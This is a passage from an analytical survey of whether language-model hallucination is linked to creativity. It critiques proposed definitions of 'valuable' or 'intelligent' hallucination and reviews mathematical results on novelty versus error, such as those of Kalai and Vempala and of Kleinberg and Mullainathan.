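The analogy with language models depends little on whether human search is fully blind. A model's output is not random, since training makes some continuations far more likely than others. If people also search with partial guidance, the two are more alike than Campbell's word "blind" suggests, though the guidance may differ. An inventor looking for a lamp filament can use what she knows about heat and metals to choose the next material, whereas a model's training favours words that are likely in the context, which may lead it back to familiar ideas.

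### Search, evaluation and intention

Bown argues against linking creativity with hallucination because he sees creativity as search combined with evaluation. He draws on Simonton and on the psychologist Teresa Amabile's point that a creative problem has no known solution. Bown considers GPT-4 an unusually good generator because it can satisfy several constraints at once, as when it proved in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many primes. He also thinks it can give useful feedback on ideas, but he argues that the user has to make the final evaluation because the model does not share the user's goals.

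Bown also suggests that it might be better to call everything GPT produces a hallucination, because the model does not check its statements against the world. Like the broadest definition of hallucination, that would make the link with creativity trivial. His description is also out of date, because many current systems test their own work by running code and adjusting their next step to the results. He had already noted that a version of GPT-4 that could do this was getting close to the full creative process.

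Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, mainly asks whether people could mistake hallucinations for signs of consciousness. She agrees that a higher temperature makes a model's output more creative and less accurate, but she calls this creativity shallow. She argues that it comes from drawing less probable words, whereas human creativity often comes from intention, context and experience. She asked several models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations who the last survivor of the *Titanic* was. At low temperatures, the older model correctly named Millvina Dean. At higher temperatures, it sometimes named Violet Jessop or Eva Hart, who also survived the sinking but died before Dean.

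These answers are less accurate but hardly more creative, so the example illustrates only half of the trade-off Šekrst describes. Campbell's theory also counters her argument about word selection, because it allows ideas to come from a random source as long as something then selects among them. Simonton gives the example of genetic algorithms, programs that solve real problems by generating variations largely at random and keeping the better ones. Randomness alone achieves much less. In an experiment by Malthouse and colleagues that Simonton describes, exposing people to randomness did not make them more creative.

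The appeal to intention is stronger for deciding who deserves credit for an idea than for deciding whether the idea is new and useful, which depends less on where it came from. Bown also thinks that much creativity has no goal. Šekrst herself thinks the line between error and invention blurs when a model makes a plausible claim that nobody can verify, since creative people also speculate beyond their evidence.

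### Comparing only the generating step

Defenders of the analogy have a good reply to Bown. The two-phase scheme from Jiang and colleagues includes a step for sorting hallucinations, rather than accepting them as they stand. Defenders can say that they are comparing hallucination only with the first step of human creativity, when people brainstorm ideas but have not yet sorted them. Campbell's theory supports this narrower comparison, because if most human variations are worthless, it is no objection that most hallucinations are worthless too.

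Accepting this reply means giving up Copernicus and Fleming as examples. People admire Copernicus for working out a whole planetary system from his idea, and Fleming for recognising what the mould had done, and neither achievement belongs to the generating step. It also means giving up the claim that falsehood has special value, because the water barrels in the greenhouse example come from the same step as the imaginary moss.

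It is also unclear why the first step should be called hallucination. A gardener who asks "What about a moss that stores heat?" is not claiming that such a moss exists. Kim and colleagues' definition of hallucination requires confidence, so the question does not qualify. Under that definition, a model that presented its guesses as guesses could hallucinate less while inventing just as much.

The remaining claim is that a model's errors are useful, which can be tested by comparing them with other sources of variety. In *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) obtained more original research proposals simply by telling the models less about the task.

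## Definitions of intelligent and valuable hallucination

Anyone testing whether a model's errors are useful must first define a useful error. Since February 2025, four groups of researchers have described a good kind of hallucination, but they disagree about whether it must be false, new or valuable.

Yang and colleagues give one answer from HIC-Bench as an example of intelligent hallucination. The task was to design a transport technology that uses quantum levitation and superconductivity to reduce traffic congestion in cities. A model proposed building levitation grids into the roads. Vehicles with superconducting plates would hover over the grids without friction, and gradients in the magnetic field would keep them in lane.

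Quantum levitation is a real effect. A superconductor cooled below a critical temperature expels magnetic fields from its interior, but some of the field can stay trapped and lock the superconductor in place above a magnet. No city has roads that levitate vehicles this way. They would need magnets along every street and a cooling system in every vehicle.

### Untrue now, but possible

Chen and Wang define a valuable hallucination as a realizable but non-realistic proposition. They write $p$ for the propositions that are true of the world now and $q$ for those that people could make true. A valuable hallucination is in the second set but not in the first:

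$$\neg p \cap q$$

"City roads contain levitation grids" qualifies, provided that "realizable" allows for enormous expense. The definition sets no limit on cost or time.

This condition excludes many ordinary errors. Nobody can now make it true that Sarah Collins travelled to Mars in 2022 or that Adam Kalai was born on 3 July, because both statements are about the past. The condition also excludes statements that contradict the laws of nature, but it admits many uninteresting errors. A model that gives Lyon as the capital of France has produced a valuable hallucination by this formula, because a French government could move the capital there.

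The formula has no term for value or novelty. Chen and Wang leave judgments of value to human feedback, which a model could learn from in further training. They describe innovative propositions as "also understood as unrealistic", which equates being new with being untrue, but the answer about Lyon is untrue without being new in any interesting sense.

Chen and Wang's two main examples have little in common. In the first, a model produces drawings for a building that does not exist but could. By that standard, every architect's plan for a new house is a valuable hallucination. In the second, they made up the term "CCCC formulas" and asked the model ChatGLM to explain their use. The response was that in chemistry the letters typically stand for concentration, composition, cross-interaction and curvature. It gave as an example an equation from the NRTL model, a real method for predicting how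 liquid mixtures behave.

The CCCC answer is certainly a hallucination, since the model described a made-up term as established usage. Its value is less clear. Chen and Wang concede that it contains no new theory and mostly renames existing ideas, but they argue that the combination could inspire researchers. They also find no apparent theoretical errors in it, but ChatGLM's version of the NRTL (non-random two-liquid) equation leaves out the parameter for non-randomness, so an engineer who copied it would get wrong results.

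Chen and Wang also applied their definition to 450 answers from another model, Qwen2.5, to questions from a Chinese test named HalluQA. With a plain prompt, 124 answers were hallucinations, and they judged 8 of those valuable. With a prompt that asked the model to describe its thinking, state its confidence and cite relevant information, 101 answers were hallucinations, and they again judged 8 valuable. The proportion of valuable hallucinations rose from 6.45% to 7.92%, as they report, but only because there were 23 fewer of the other hallucinations.

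HalluQA is poorly suited to finding valuable hallucinations because its questions have right answers, and many of them concern myths, superstitions and pseudoscience. Eight in 450 is therefore a poor guide to what happens when people ask a model for ideas. Chen and Wang suggest that human raters should rank an answer without hallucinations above one with a valuable hallucination. That ranking makes sense for factual questions but would make little sense for creative work such as architecture.

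### Three scores and no test of truth

In words, Yang and colleagues describe intelligent hallucinations as innovative content that is out of line with reality but rests on plausible reasoning. To count them, they use a rule. A language model acting as judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 on three scales, and an answer is an intelligent hallucination if

$$\text{originality} \ge 4, \quad \text{value} \ge 4, \quad \text{feasibility} \ge 3$$

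On the judge's scales, a 4 for originality means a highly novel approach with little earlier research behind it, and a 4 for value means a significant improvement on current methods. A 3 for feasibility means the idea would work under specific assumptions but be hard to carry out. A 5 for feasibility means people could easily carry it out with small changes to existing techniques.

The rule no longer requires an answer to be out of line with reality. The same prompt tells the judge to finish with a separate mark, "Hallucination: Yes/No", but Yang and colleagues do not use this mark in the three thresholds. An answer that scores 5 on every scale, contains nothing false and receives a "No" still counts as an intelligent hallucination.

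The same separation appears in Algorithm 1, which Yang and colleagues use to improve their prompts automatically. The algorithm keeps one good answer and one bad answer to show the model as examples. If a new answer passes the three thresholds and has the best total so far, it becomes the good example. The algorithm then checks the hallucination mark, regardless of the scores, and if the mark is "Yes", the answer becomes the new bad example. The same answer can therefore become both the good and the bad example.

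In practice, very few intelligent hallucinations can be answers in which the judges detected a hallucination. With one model and one prompt, 71.1% of answers were intelligent hallucinations and 0.3% were defective. If the defective answers are those the judges marked as hallucinations, as appears to be the case, the judges detected no hallucination in more than 99% of that model's intelligent hallucinations.

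The rule for defective hallucinations has a different fault. In their introduction, Yang and colleagues define these as content that contradicts established facts or scientific principles. But the prompt tells the judge to mark "Yes" if any one of five conditions holds:

- the answer does not meet the core requirements of the question
- it deviates from reality
- it contradicts established scientific principles
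- it gives irrelevant information without addressing the problem
- it contains false information or made-up claims

An answer can meet the first and fourth conditions without containing anything false. Another answer to the levitation question suggested that working with local governments could ensure compliance with regulations and help with urban planning. This is true enough but dull, and the human reviewer classified it as defective because it did not address the task. A second printed example recommends emotion recognition for robots, although the question was about controlling robots through reinforcement learning.

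Counting off-topic answers as hallucinations is defensible, since Huang and colleagues' faithfulness category also includes departures from the user's instructions. But it makes the results harder to interpret. If a new prompt halves the rate of defective hallucinations, the model may be making fewer false statements, or it may only be giving fewer off-topic answers.

"Deviates from reality" is too broad in another way, because taken literally it covers the levitation road and every other invention that nobody has built yet. A judge who read it that way would mark all the intelligent hallucinations "Yes". The low defective rates suggest that the judges did not read it so literally.

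The human reviewers come closer to the definition in words, because they look for the unrealistic part of each intelligent hallucination. For the levitation road, the reviewer names frictionless hovering and widespread superconducting vehicles, which current technology and energy supplies do not allow. Reviewers likewise judge a fabric that stores electricity, a sleep drug with two actions and an array of gyroscopes to be sound ideas that nobody can fully achieve yet. All four comments are about feasibility, which already has its own score, and none identifies a false statement about the world as it is.

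The levitation road's place in the category is also debatable. Under the prompt, the judge must give no more than 3 for originality to an answer that only combines existing concepts without a new mechanism. The question already included levitation, superconductors and traffic, so the answer added little more than where to put the magnets and how to steer. A strict judge could have given it a 3, which would have removed it from the category. The value scale also caps answers at 3 if they do not "demonstrate security improvements", which might suit a task on secure communications but makes little sense for a question about hovering cars.

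### Paths through latent space

*Position: Reframing Hallucination*, a 2026 conference paper, divides hallucinations into two types. Type I is noise that conflicts with the facts. Type II is "factually novel but structurally coherent" and includes what the paper calls exploratory hypotheses. The levitation road seems to be Type II, since it is not part of established knowledge and its parts fit together.

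The CCCC answer is harder to classify because it conflicts with the facts, as Type I does, but is also new and coherent, as Type II is. Many of the most troublesome hallucinations are like this, because people are more likely to believe a falsehood that is fluent and well organised.

*Position* bases the distinction on geometry, which might settle such cases. A model converts text into long lists of numbers, and each list marks a point in a high-dimensional space called the latent space. A geodesic is the shortest route between two points in a curved space. The shortest flight from London to Tokyo, for example, runs far to the north and looks like a detour on most flat maps. *Position* proposes that valuable hallucinations similarly follow geodesics through the full latent space, and look like errors only when projected onto the smaller surface that represents established knowledge.

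This account needs evidence that good ideas follow such paths. Fluent falsehoods might follow them too, since training makes a model good at smooth continuations of every kind. An idea can also lie off the surface of established knowledge because it is nonsense.

To test the claim, researchers would first have to choose which layer of the model to examine, how to define distance in it, and where each path starts and ends. Engineers who had not seen the measurements would then sort a set of answers into noise and promising ideas. The levitation road would need to be paired with an equally fluent but physically impossible idea, such as a road whose superconductors supply unlimited free energy. If the hypothesis is right, the promising ideas should follow paths closer to geodesics than their impossible counterparts do, and the difference should hold in models and subjects that the researchers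 had not used to develop their method. The researchers should also include ordinary correct answers. If those follow paths as direct as the promising ideas do, the geometry reflects coherence rather than anything specific to discovery.

*Position* reports experiments in which discovery peaked at a critical level of instability. It describes this as a thermodynamic phase transition, like ice melting. Even if this is right, it concerns how much randomness helps. Good ideas could be most common at that level of instability without following geodesics.

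A rival geometric theory has already done badly in a roughly similar test, reported in *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026). The theory sorts hallucinations into answers that drift towards the centre of the space when the context is weak, answers that settle in a coherent but wrong cluster, and answers to questions for which the model has no cluster. Researchers induced each type and compared them over 20 independent runs. Only the third type stood out consistently, while the first two separated in at most 3 runs.

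*From Prerequisites to Predictions* also describes a statistical mistake that can affect tests of the geodesic claim. The tokens in one answer depend on one another, so counting each token as a separate observation makes it seem that there is much more evidence than there is. In this study, that mistake inflated the effects by a factor of 4 to 16. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*, proposes another set of three types with their own geometric signatures, so researchers don't yet agree on which regions or paths matter.

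### Beyond current evidence

In a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Yan and colleagues base their criterion on evidence. They consider outputs that current evidence cannot verify, which most naturally means that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes them. This resembles the older category of extrinsic hallucination, but it compares outputs with everything people currently know instead of a single source document.

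Existing evidence shows that superconductors can hover over magnets, but not whether levitation roads would reduce a city's congestion. Reducing congestion was the point of the task, yet the answer never mentions it. The levitation road therefore meets the criterion because its benefits are unproven, whereas it meets Chen and Wang's because such roads do not exist.

A criterion based on evidence also works well for Copernicus, whose system went beyond the evidence of 1543 without being false. But under this criterion, a new measurement can remove a statement from the category even if its wording stays the same. Unverifiable statements also may not be worth verifying, such as the claim that Julius Caesar ate an even number of olives in his lifetime.

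The four criteria share surprisingly little:

| Definition | Truth | Novelty | Value | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable hallucination (Chen and Wang) | Not true now | Not in the formula | Left to human feedback | People could make it true |
| Intelligent hallucination (Yang and colleagues) | No requirement | At least 4 of 5 | At least 4 of 5 | At least 3 of 5 |
| Type II (*Position*) | Outside established knowledge | Required | Sought, with no stated minimum | Must be coherent, which is weaker |
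| Unverifiable output (Yan and colleagues) | Current evidence cannot settle it | Not in the criterion | Not in the criterion | Not in the criterion |

The levitation road arguably satisfies all of these definitions, but for different reasons. Other outputs satisfy only some. The wrong capital of France is a valuable hallucination under Chen and Wang's formula but not under the other definitions. A brilliant and practical proposal with no false statements is an intelligent hallucination, but it might not stay unverifiable for long if someone can test it in an afternoon. Researchers who use different definitions of "good hallucinations" may therefore be measuring different things.

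### Can a proposal be a hallucination?

A more basic objection is that the levitation road isn't a hallucination of any kind. Yang and colleagues asked for a design, and the model supplied one. A design is not a claim that something exists, so, like a recipe, it is neither true nor false. People judge it by whether it would work and whether they want it.

The gyroscope answer in HIC-Bench begins with the word "Adopt", so it is a recommendation, which may be good or bad advice but can't be untrue. Yang and colleagues also cite "hallucinated" proteins, which researchers designed by computer and then tested in the laboratory, where some were stable and functional. A protein design is a hypothesis about how a chain of amino acids will fold, and nobody involved believed that the protein already existed.

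Proposals can still contain falsehoods, because they usually include claims about how the world works. The levitation answer implies that magnetic gradients can keep a vehicle in its lane, which is plausible. It also implies that the vehicle would hover "frictionlessly", which is an exaggeration, since the vehicle would still face at least air resistance. That word is the only possible hallucination in the ordinary sense, and it adds no value to the answer, because the road would be just as original, useful and feasible without it.

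Glazer and colleagues avoid the difficulty by not looking for good hallucinations. For their experiments, they define a hallucination as a fluent but incorrect answer to a factual question, and they measure creativity separately, mainly on short stories. They accept that this definition is narrow. It doesn't cover the levitation road, which has no reference answer, but it separates hallucination from creativity so that researchers can test whether the two are connected.

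People usually signal whether they are offering an idea or reporting a fact, but models often do not. The levitation answer uses the present tense to describe grids that "enable" vehicles to hover, as a brochure for a working system would. Yang and colleagues warn users not to mistake intelligent hallucinations for reality.

But HIC-Bench is weak evidence for this reply because its instructions discourage signals that an answer is speculative. They limit answers to 70 tokens and tell the model to avoid unsupported speculation, so adding "this is only a guess" would use up some of those tokens and show that the model had not followed the instructions. The two answers that Yang and colleagues print as defective are more guarded than the levitation answer, with phrases such as "could facilitate" and "may improve". A reader who has seen the question also already knows that the answer is a proposal.

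Chen and Wang's experiments support the reply better. ChatGLM's answer gave no sign that CCCC formulas were unfamiliar to the model, and someone who trusted the question would have come away believing they were real. In a test with Qwen2.5, Chen and Wang compared the model's stated confidence (low, medium or high) with the quality of its answers, scoring 2 for no hallucination, 1 for a valuable hallucination and 0 for a worthless one. The correlation was 0.009, so the model's confidence was almost useless for deciding whether to believe an answer. This is a fair example of the problem, although it covers only one model from 2024 and uses a coarse scale, and the OpenAI model that declined half of the SimpleQA questions shows that training can produce better results.

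The reply shows that some proposals mislead people. But in those cases, as with the gardener's moss, the presentation is at fault, not the idea, and an opening such as "One option would be" is enough to correct it.

### From hallucination to hypothesis

In *Crossing the Chasm from LLM Hallucinations to Invention via Abduction*, Galitsky (2026) comes close to accepting the objection but keeps the word "hallucination". He argues that invention begins when somebody interprets a speculative output "as a hypothesis rather than a fact". Abduction, the method in his title, is reasoning from something that needs explaining to a hypothesis that would explain it.

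His main example concerns a chemical reactor in which gas or liquid flows through a fixed bed of catalyst. An engineer asked a model whether such a reactor could regulate its own temperature without external controls. The model's answer was an "internal oscillatory catalytic feedback mechanism", in which hot spots would move along the bed and even out the heat. Standard reactor theory does not support this. The engineer treated it as a hypothesis anyway, checked it against what is known about energy and heat transport, and rejected it. The exercise led to a design that varies the catalyst's activity along the bed and adds inserts that conduct heat well.

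Galitsky expresses the method in logic. Let $T$ be the background theory, $O$ the goal, $IC$ the constraints and $H$ a set of proposed design features. Then $H$ is an invention if

$$T \cup H \models O, \qquad T \cup H \cup IC \not\models \bot, \qquad H \not\subseteq \text{known standard design}$$

The proposed features, combined with the background theory, must achieve the goal. They must also go beyond what engineers already do, without contradicting the constraints. In this scheme, a hallucination is a candidate feature that has a low prior probability or is likely to break a constraint.

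The levitation road fails the first condition as it stands. It was meant to reduce congestion, but the answer doesn't explain how hovering would do that, and hovering vehicles would take up about as much room as ordinary ones. Someone could supply the explanation, perhaps by arguing that precise steering would let vehicles travel closer together. This test is more demanding than the HIC-Bench thresholds, but it shows an engineer which part of the idea needs work.

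Galitsky credits the hallucination with widening the search, but the reactor case supports this less than he thinks. His list of candidate features includes the graded catalyst, the conducting inserts and the model's oscillating feedback, and the logic would lead to the same design without the feedback. The false explanation might have given the engineer the idea for the catalyst and inserts. But the engineer had already asked for a reactor that needed no external control, and that question may have been enough to suggest them.

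### Which definitions survive

Given this objection, the HIC-Bench rule is a reasonable measure of good proposals but not a sound definition of hallucination. Yang and colleagues could repair it by requiring the judge to quote a false or unsupported statement from each answer before counting it, though they would probably then find far fewer intelligent hallucinations. Type II fails for the same reason, and *Position* partly acknowledges this by describing its good outputs as hypotheses. The claim about geodesics could still be true as a claim about good hypotheses.

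Chen and Wang's definition works if it covers only propositions that the model asserts as already true. Suppose a musician asks a model how to turn a photograph of sheet music into sound, and the model directs her to a nonexistent menu command in a well-known app. She complains to the developer, who likes the idea and adds the command. The model's statement was false when she read it, but it was realizable, and valuable enough for the developer to realize it. The building plans and the levitation road do not qualify, because neither was presented as already existing.

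Yan and colleagues' criterion also holds for statements that a model presents as settled, provided that hallucination includes unsupported statements as well as false ones. An example would be "Levitation roads reduce congestion by a third", which is stated confidently and without support but might be true.

Rewording an error as a suggestion can make people less likely to act on it, though. If the model had suggested adding such a command to the app, the musician might have agreed and forgotten about it. She wrote to the developer because she believed the command existed and couldn't find it.

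## Mathematical results on novelty and error

Mathematicians who study hallucination mostly ask whether a model that produces new statements must also produce false ones, not which errors are valuable. Since 2023, they have proved that the answer is yes under some assumptions and no under others. The answer depends largely on how much can be inferred from the training text about statements it does not contain.

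### Lee's measure of creativity

Jiang and colleagues relied on a 2023 paper by Lee for mathematical support. *Shakespearean Sparks* (2025), a study of hallucination and creativity in the layers of language models, also cites that paper. Lee defines a hallucination as an improbable token that does not fit the context or the real world. By this definition, a widely repeated myth may not be a hallucination, because a model can give it a high probability.

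Lee measures creativity at each step by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, divided by the largest entropy possible for that vocabulary:

$$C = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln N}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $N$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability evenly. For the four words that could follow "So long and thanks for", $C$ is 0.14 at a temperature of 0.1, about 0.88 at 1, and almost 1 at 10. A model that gives every token the same probability gets the highest possible score, but it writes gibberish. $C$ therefore measures unpredictability and has no term for usefulness.

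Lee assumes that hallucination can enhance creativity by letting a model explore beyond the most probable tokens, and concludes from this assumption that creativity is higher when hallucination is present. The derivation also uses a lemma that improbable tokens are associated with high entropy, which is false in general. A model with a two-word vocabulary that gives one word a probability of 0.99 will still draw the other about once in a hundred times, although $C$ is only 0.08. A model can also have high entropy with no risk of error, as when it picks a name for a character in a story.

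To model the trade-off, Lee adds prediction error and creativity in one objective, with a weight $\alpha$ that sets their relative importance. In the paper's storytelling example, a high $\alpha$ gives cautious, plausible text, while a low $\alpha$ gives more varied text with more hallucination. Lee conjectures that a best value of $\alpha$ exists. But Lee also finds that the second derivative of the objective with respect to $\alpha$ is zero everywhere, so the objective is a straight line in $\alpha$ and, unless it is flat, has its best point at one end. Lee leaves testing on real tasks as an open problem, yet claims in the abstract to "identify an optimal balance that maximizes model performance".

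Lee defines creativity so that it rises with randomness, and assumes that hallucination helps. Papers are therefore wrong to cite Lee as proof that hallucination and creativity are linked. Only experiments on real models can show whether more randomness makes their answers more creative, more false or both.

### Why a good predictor makes things up

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a version of the claim in its title. It starts with the example of a sentence stating that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a model that writes such sentences from scratch will nearly always write false ones, because most combinations of person, food, place and day never happened.

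Kalai and Vempala call arbitrary pieces of information factoids. They call true factoids facts and false ones hallucinations. Nobody can work out the truth of an unseen factoid from other facts, unlike the truth of "572 is less than 120,523", which anyone who understands numbers can see. To show that hallucination does not require bad data, they assume ideal conditions: the training text contains no errors, the world never changes, each document states at most one factoid and there is no prompt.

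Their argument uses two quantities. One is the missing mass, the probability that the next document from the same source will state a fact absent from the training data. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate it by counting the things that have appeared exactly once. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%.

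The other quantity is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to a model by grouping the factoids to which it gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if the factoids in each group have that probability in real text on average. This can be true even if most of the factoids in a group are false. For example, a model could give a million unseen lunches the same tiny probability and be calibrated, although hardly any of them took place.

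Now suppose that half of all new posts about lunch report lunches that the training data lacks. A calibrated model has to give about half of its probability to unseen lunches. It has no way to tell which of them happened, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that half goes to lunches that nobody ate. In Kalai and Vempala's simplest version, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

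$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge M - m - 300\,\frac{\text{number of facts}}{\text{number of possible hallucinations}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

$M$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of documents $n$, and $m$ is the model's miscalibration. If $M$ is 0.5, $m$ is 0, there are a million possible hallucinations for every fact, and $n$ is one million, the hallucination rate is at least 0.5 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 49%.

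The general lower bound could not be much higher, because Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated model that hallucinates no more than the bound requires. This model usually repeats a fact from its training data and otherwise picks an unseen factoid at random, so it regularly produces new statements without any creativity.

Despite its title, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" says that hallucination is not inevitable. Further training after pretraining can reduce it, though this makes the model somewhat less calibrated. The paper also finds no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear repeatedly in its training data. Book and article titles usually appear repeatedly, so Kalai and Vempala suspect that invented references have other causes, such as models with too little capacity to store every title.

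Kalai and Vempala compare an invented book title with the inequality 17 < 124,398. Perhaps neither has ever appeared in print, but people know they can make up true inequalities and not the titles of existing books. This comparison matters more for creativity than the theorem does. Much original work resembles the inequality. For example, a composer who writes a new canon knows the rules it must satisfy and can check that it does before anyone plays it.

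### From innovation to hallucination

Kalai and Vempala's theorem suggests a possible escape, which is to give up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that within the same framework this works only if the model also gives up saying anything new. They use "innovation" for any output absent from the training data, good or bad. Their results need these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
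|---|---|---|
| $K$ | The largest number of facts there could be | 1,000 |
| $U$ | The set of statements absent from the training data | |
| $\lvert U\rvert$ | The number of statements in $U$ | 1,000,000 |
| $H$ | The set of hallucinations, or false statements | |
| $g(U)$ | The innovation rate, or the probability the model gives to $U$ | 20% |
| $g(H)$ | The hallucination rate, or the probability the model gives to $H$ | To be found |
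| $d$ | The accepted risk that the guarantee fails | 0.1 |

One half of the connection is easy. Every statement in the training data is true by assumption, so a false statement must be absent from it. A model that hallucinates therefore innovates. To show that an innovating model almost certainly hallucinates, Das and Srivastava reason as follows:

1. The model gives some probability, however small, to at least one unseen statement.
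2. Given the training data, every unseen statement has the same chance $q$ of being true.
3. The expected number of true unseen statements is then $q$ times $|U|$. It can't exceed $K$, so $q$ is at most $K/|U|$.
4. The statement in step 1 is therefore false with a probability of at least $1 - K/|U|$, and if it is false, the model has given some probability to a falsehood.

In the example, $K/|U|$ is 0.001, so an innovating model hallucinates with a probability of at least 99.9%. A model "hallucinates" here if it gives any falsehood a probability above zero, even one in a billion. The 99.9% reflects uncertainty about which statements are true, given the training data, not the share of the model's answers that are false.

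Das and Srivastava then derive how often the model must hallucinate. With a probability of at least $1 - d$,

$$g(H) \ge g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{d\,|U|}\right)$$

The fraction is 1,000 / (0.1 × 1,000,000), or 0.01. With an innovation rate of 20%, there is therefore at least a 90% probability that the hallucination rate is at least 0.2 × 0.99, or 19.8%.

The model assigns 20% of its probability to unseen statements. On average, at most one unseen statement in a thousand is true, so true novelties should receive an average of no more than 0.02% of the model's probability. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative has at most a one in ten chance of reaching ten times its average. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that true novelties receive no more than 0.2%, which leaves at least 19.8% for false ones.

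A different argument sets a much smaller minimum for the hallucination rate, but with more certainty. With a probability of at least 99.9%, the rate is at least $g(U)/(K+1)$, or about 0.02%. If the model spreads its 20% over many unseen statements, at most 1,000 of them can be true, so some of the probability must go to false ones. If it puts a large share on one statement, that statement is probably false.

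Das and Srivastava also show that, in their framework, a larger corpus cannot eliminate hallucination as long as the model keeps innovating. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound includes a penalty that grows with the training data, and with the numbers above, the bound guarantees nothing once the model has seen 99 statements. Kalai and Vempala removed that penalty by adding another assumption. Das and Srivastava reach their result without the penalty or the extra assumption.

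### Equally likely to be true

The argument depends mainly on step 2. This step is reasonable for lunches and birthdays, because knowing a thousand people's birthdays gives no clue to the next person's, but it describes most new ideas poorly. An engineer who proposes an untried alloy expects it to do better than a random mixture of metals, based on alloys she already knows. In Simonton's terms, Das and Srivastava treat every new statement as completely blind.

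Suppose instead that a model could use its training data to pick out 1,000 unseen statements, half of them true. If it spread its 20% evenly over these, its hallucination rate would be 10%. With perfect judgement, it could innovate at the same rate and never hallucinate. The theorem assumes that no such model is possible, so it cannot show that creative models must make errors. Creativity differs from mere novelty largely in the ability to tell promising ideas from bad ones, which the theorem assumes models lack.

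Das and Srivastava also prove a version that allows for some judgement. In it, an unseen statement may be up to $r$ times as likely to be true as the average one, and the bound becomes $g(U)(1 - rK/(d|U|))$. The bound works well when $r$ is small. For the model for which half the chosen statements are true, $r$ is at least 500. The expression in brackets is then −4 or lower, so the bound guarantees nothing.

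The framework also defines a fact unusually, as any statement that has some chance of appearing in the source of the training data. Das and Srivastava explain that a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. By this standard, a correct proof of a new theorem would be a hallucination. They describe innovation and hallucination as "two sides of the same coin", but part of the resemblance comes from this definition.

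Das and Srivastava interpret hallucination as a consequence of innovation without feedback on meaning. They suggest that if someone evaluates a model's outputs and adjusts the model accordingly, hallucination may fall while innovation continues. The composer who checks her canon against the rules gets this kind of feedback.

Das and Srivastava also tested the connection on n-gram models, simple programs that predict each word from the previous few. One test used 10,000 artificial records, each giving a person's name, date of birth, birthplace, degree, college, job and employer. They trained the models on a sample of these records. A generated record counted as an innovation if it was not in the sample, and as a hallucination if it was not in the full set. The two rates were exactly equal. They admit that this was predictable, since nothing in one record helps a model to guess another.

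The other test used 2,350 short customer reviews. A person labelled about 900 of the generated texts, and four large language models also served as judges. They counted a text as a hallucination if it neither was nor could be a review. Innovation and hallucination rose and fell together across the models that generated the texts, whichever judge did the scoring. This also held when Das and Srivastava ignored new texts that were almost identical in meaning to a training review.

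But a garbled text can fail this test without containing anything false. N-gram models splice together fragments of their training text, so their new sentences often make no sense. A current language model can easily write a new review that any judge would accept, so its innovation rate could be high and its hallucination rate, by this measure, close to zero. Das and Srivastava say it remains unclear whether their finding extends to modern models.

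### New output without errors

A model can produce new output without errors if it has enough information about the possible rules. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved this in *Language Generation in the Limit* for a game between a generator and an adversary. A language in this game is any infinite set of valid strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. The adversary secretly chooses a language from a list, which may be infinite, and reveals its strings one at a time in any order. After each one, the generator has to produce a valid string from the language that the adversary has not yet revealed, and it is never told whether its answers were valid.

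Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that one method is guaranteed to produce only new, valid strings after some finite number of steps. This is surprising because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had proved decades earlier that a learner often cannot determine which language the adversary chose. Generating valid strings is therefore easier than identifying the language. Suppose the list contains two languages, one made of all possible strings and the other only of strings with an even number of letters. If all the examples so far have an even number of letters, the learner can't determine which language they come from. It can still generate a valid string, because any new string with an even number of letters belongs to both languages.

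The contrast with Das and Srivastava arises because each example in the game rules out every language that does not contain it, and so gives information about which unseen strings are valid. Das and Srivastava assume instead that the training data never makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another.

The generator's caution makes it leave out valid strings. If the adversary chose the language of all strings, the generator produces no string with an odd number of letters until one appears among the examples. With an infinite list of candidate languages, the method may have to keep narrowing its output forever. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe this as a tension between validity and breadth. They compare the method's early mistakes to hallucination and its later narrowness to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a small part of the range it should cover.

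Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that a large class of generators faces a tension between ceasing to make errors and covering the whole language. A generator in this class can do both if and only if a learner could eventually identify the language from its examples. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, independently reached similar negative results. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) confirmed the tension for every formal notion of breadth in those two lines of work.

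Researchers at OpenAI summarised this work in 2025 by saying that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises will either produce invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. This is correct, but Kleinberg and Wei (2025) found in *Density Measures for Language Generation* that a generator can avoid errors and still cover a positive fraction of the language. The largest fraction that can be guaranteed in general is one half. Even a generator that knew the language could do no better, because the adversary supplying the examples can reveal about half the strings first, and those don't count towards the generator's share. If the generator could produce three strings for each example, the limit would be three quarters.

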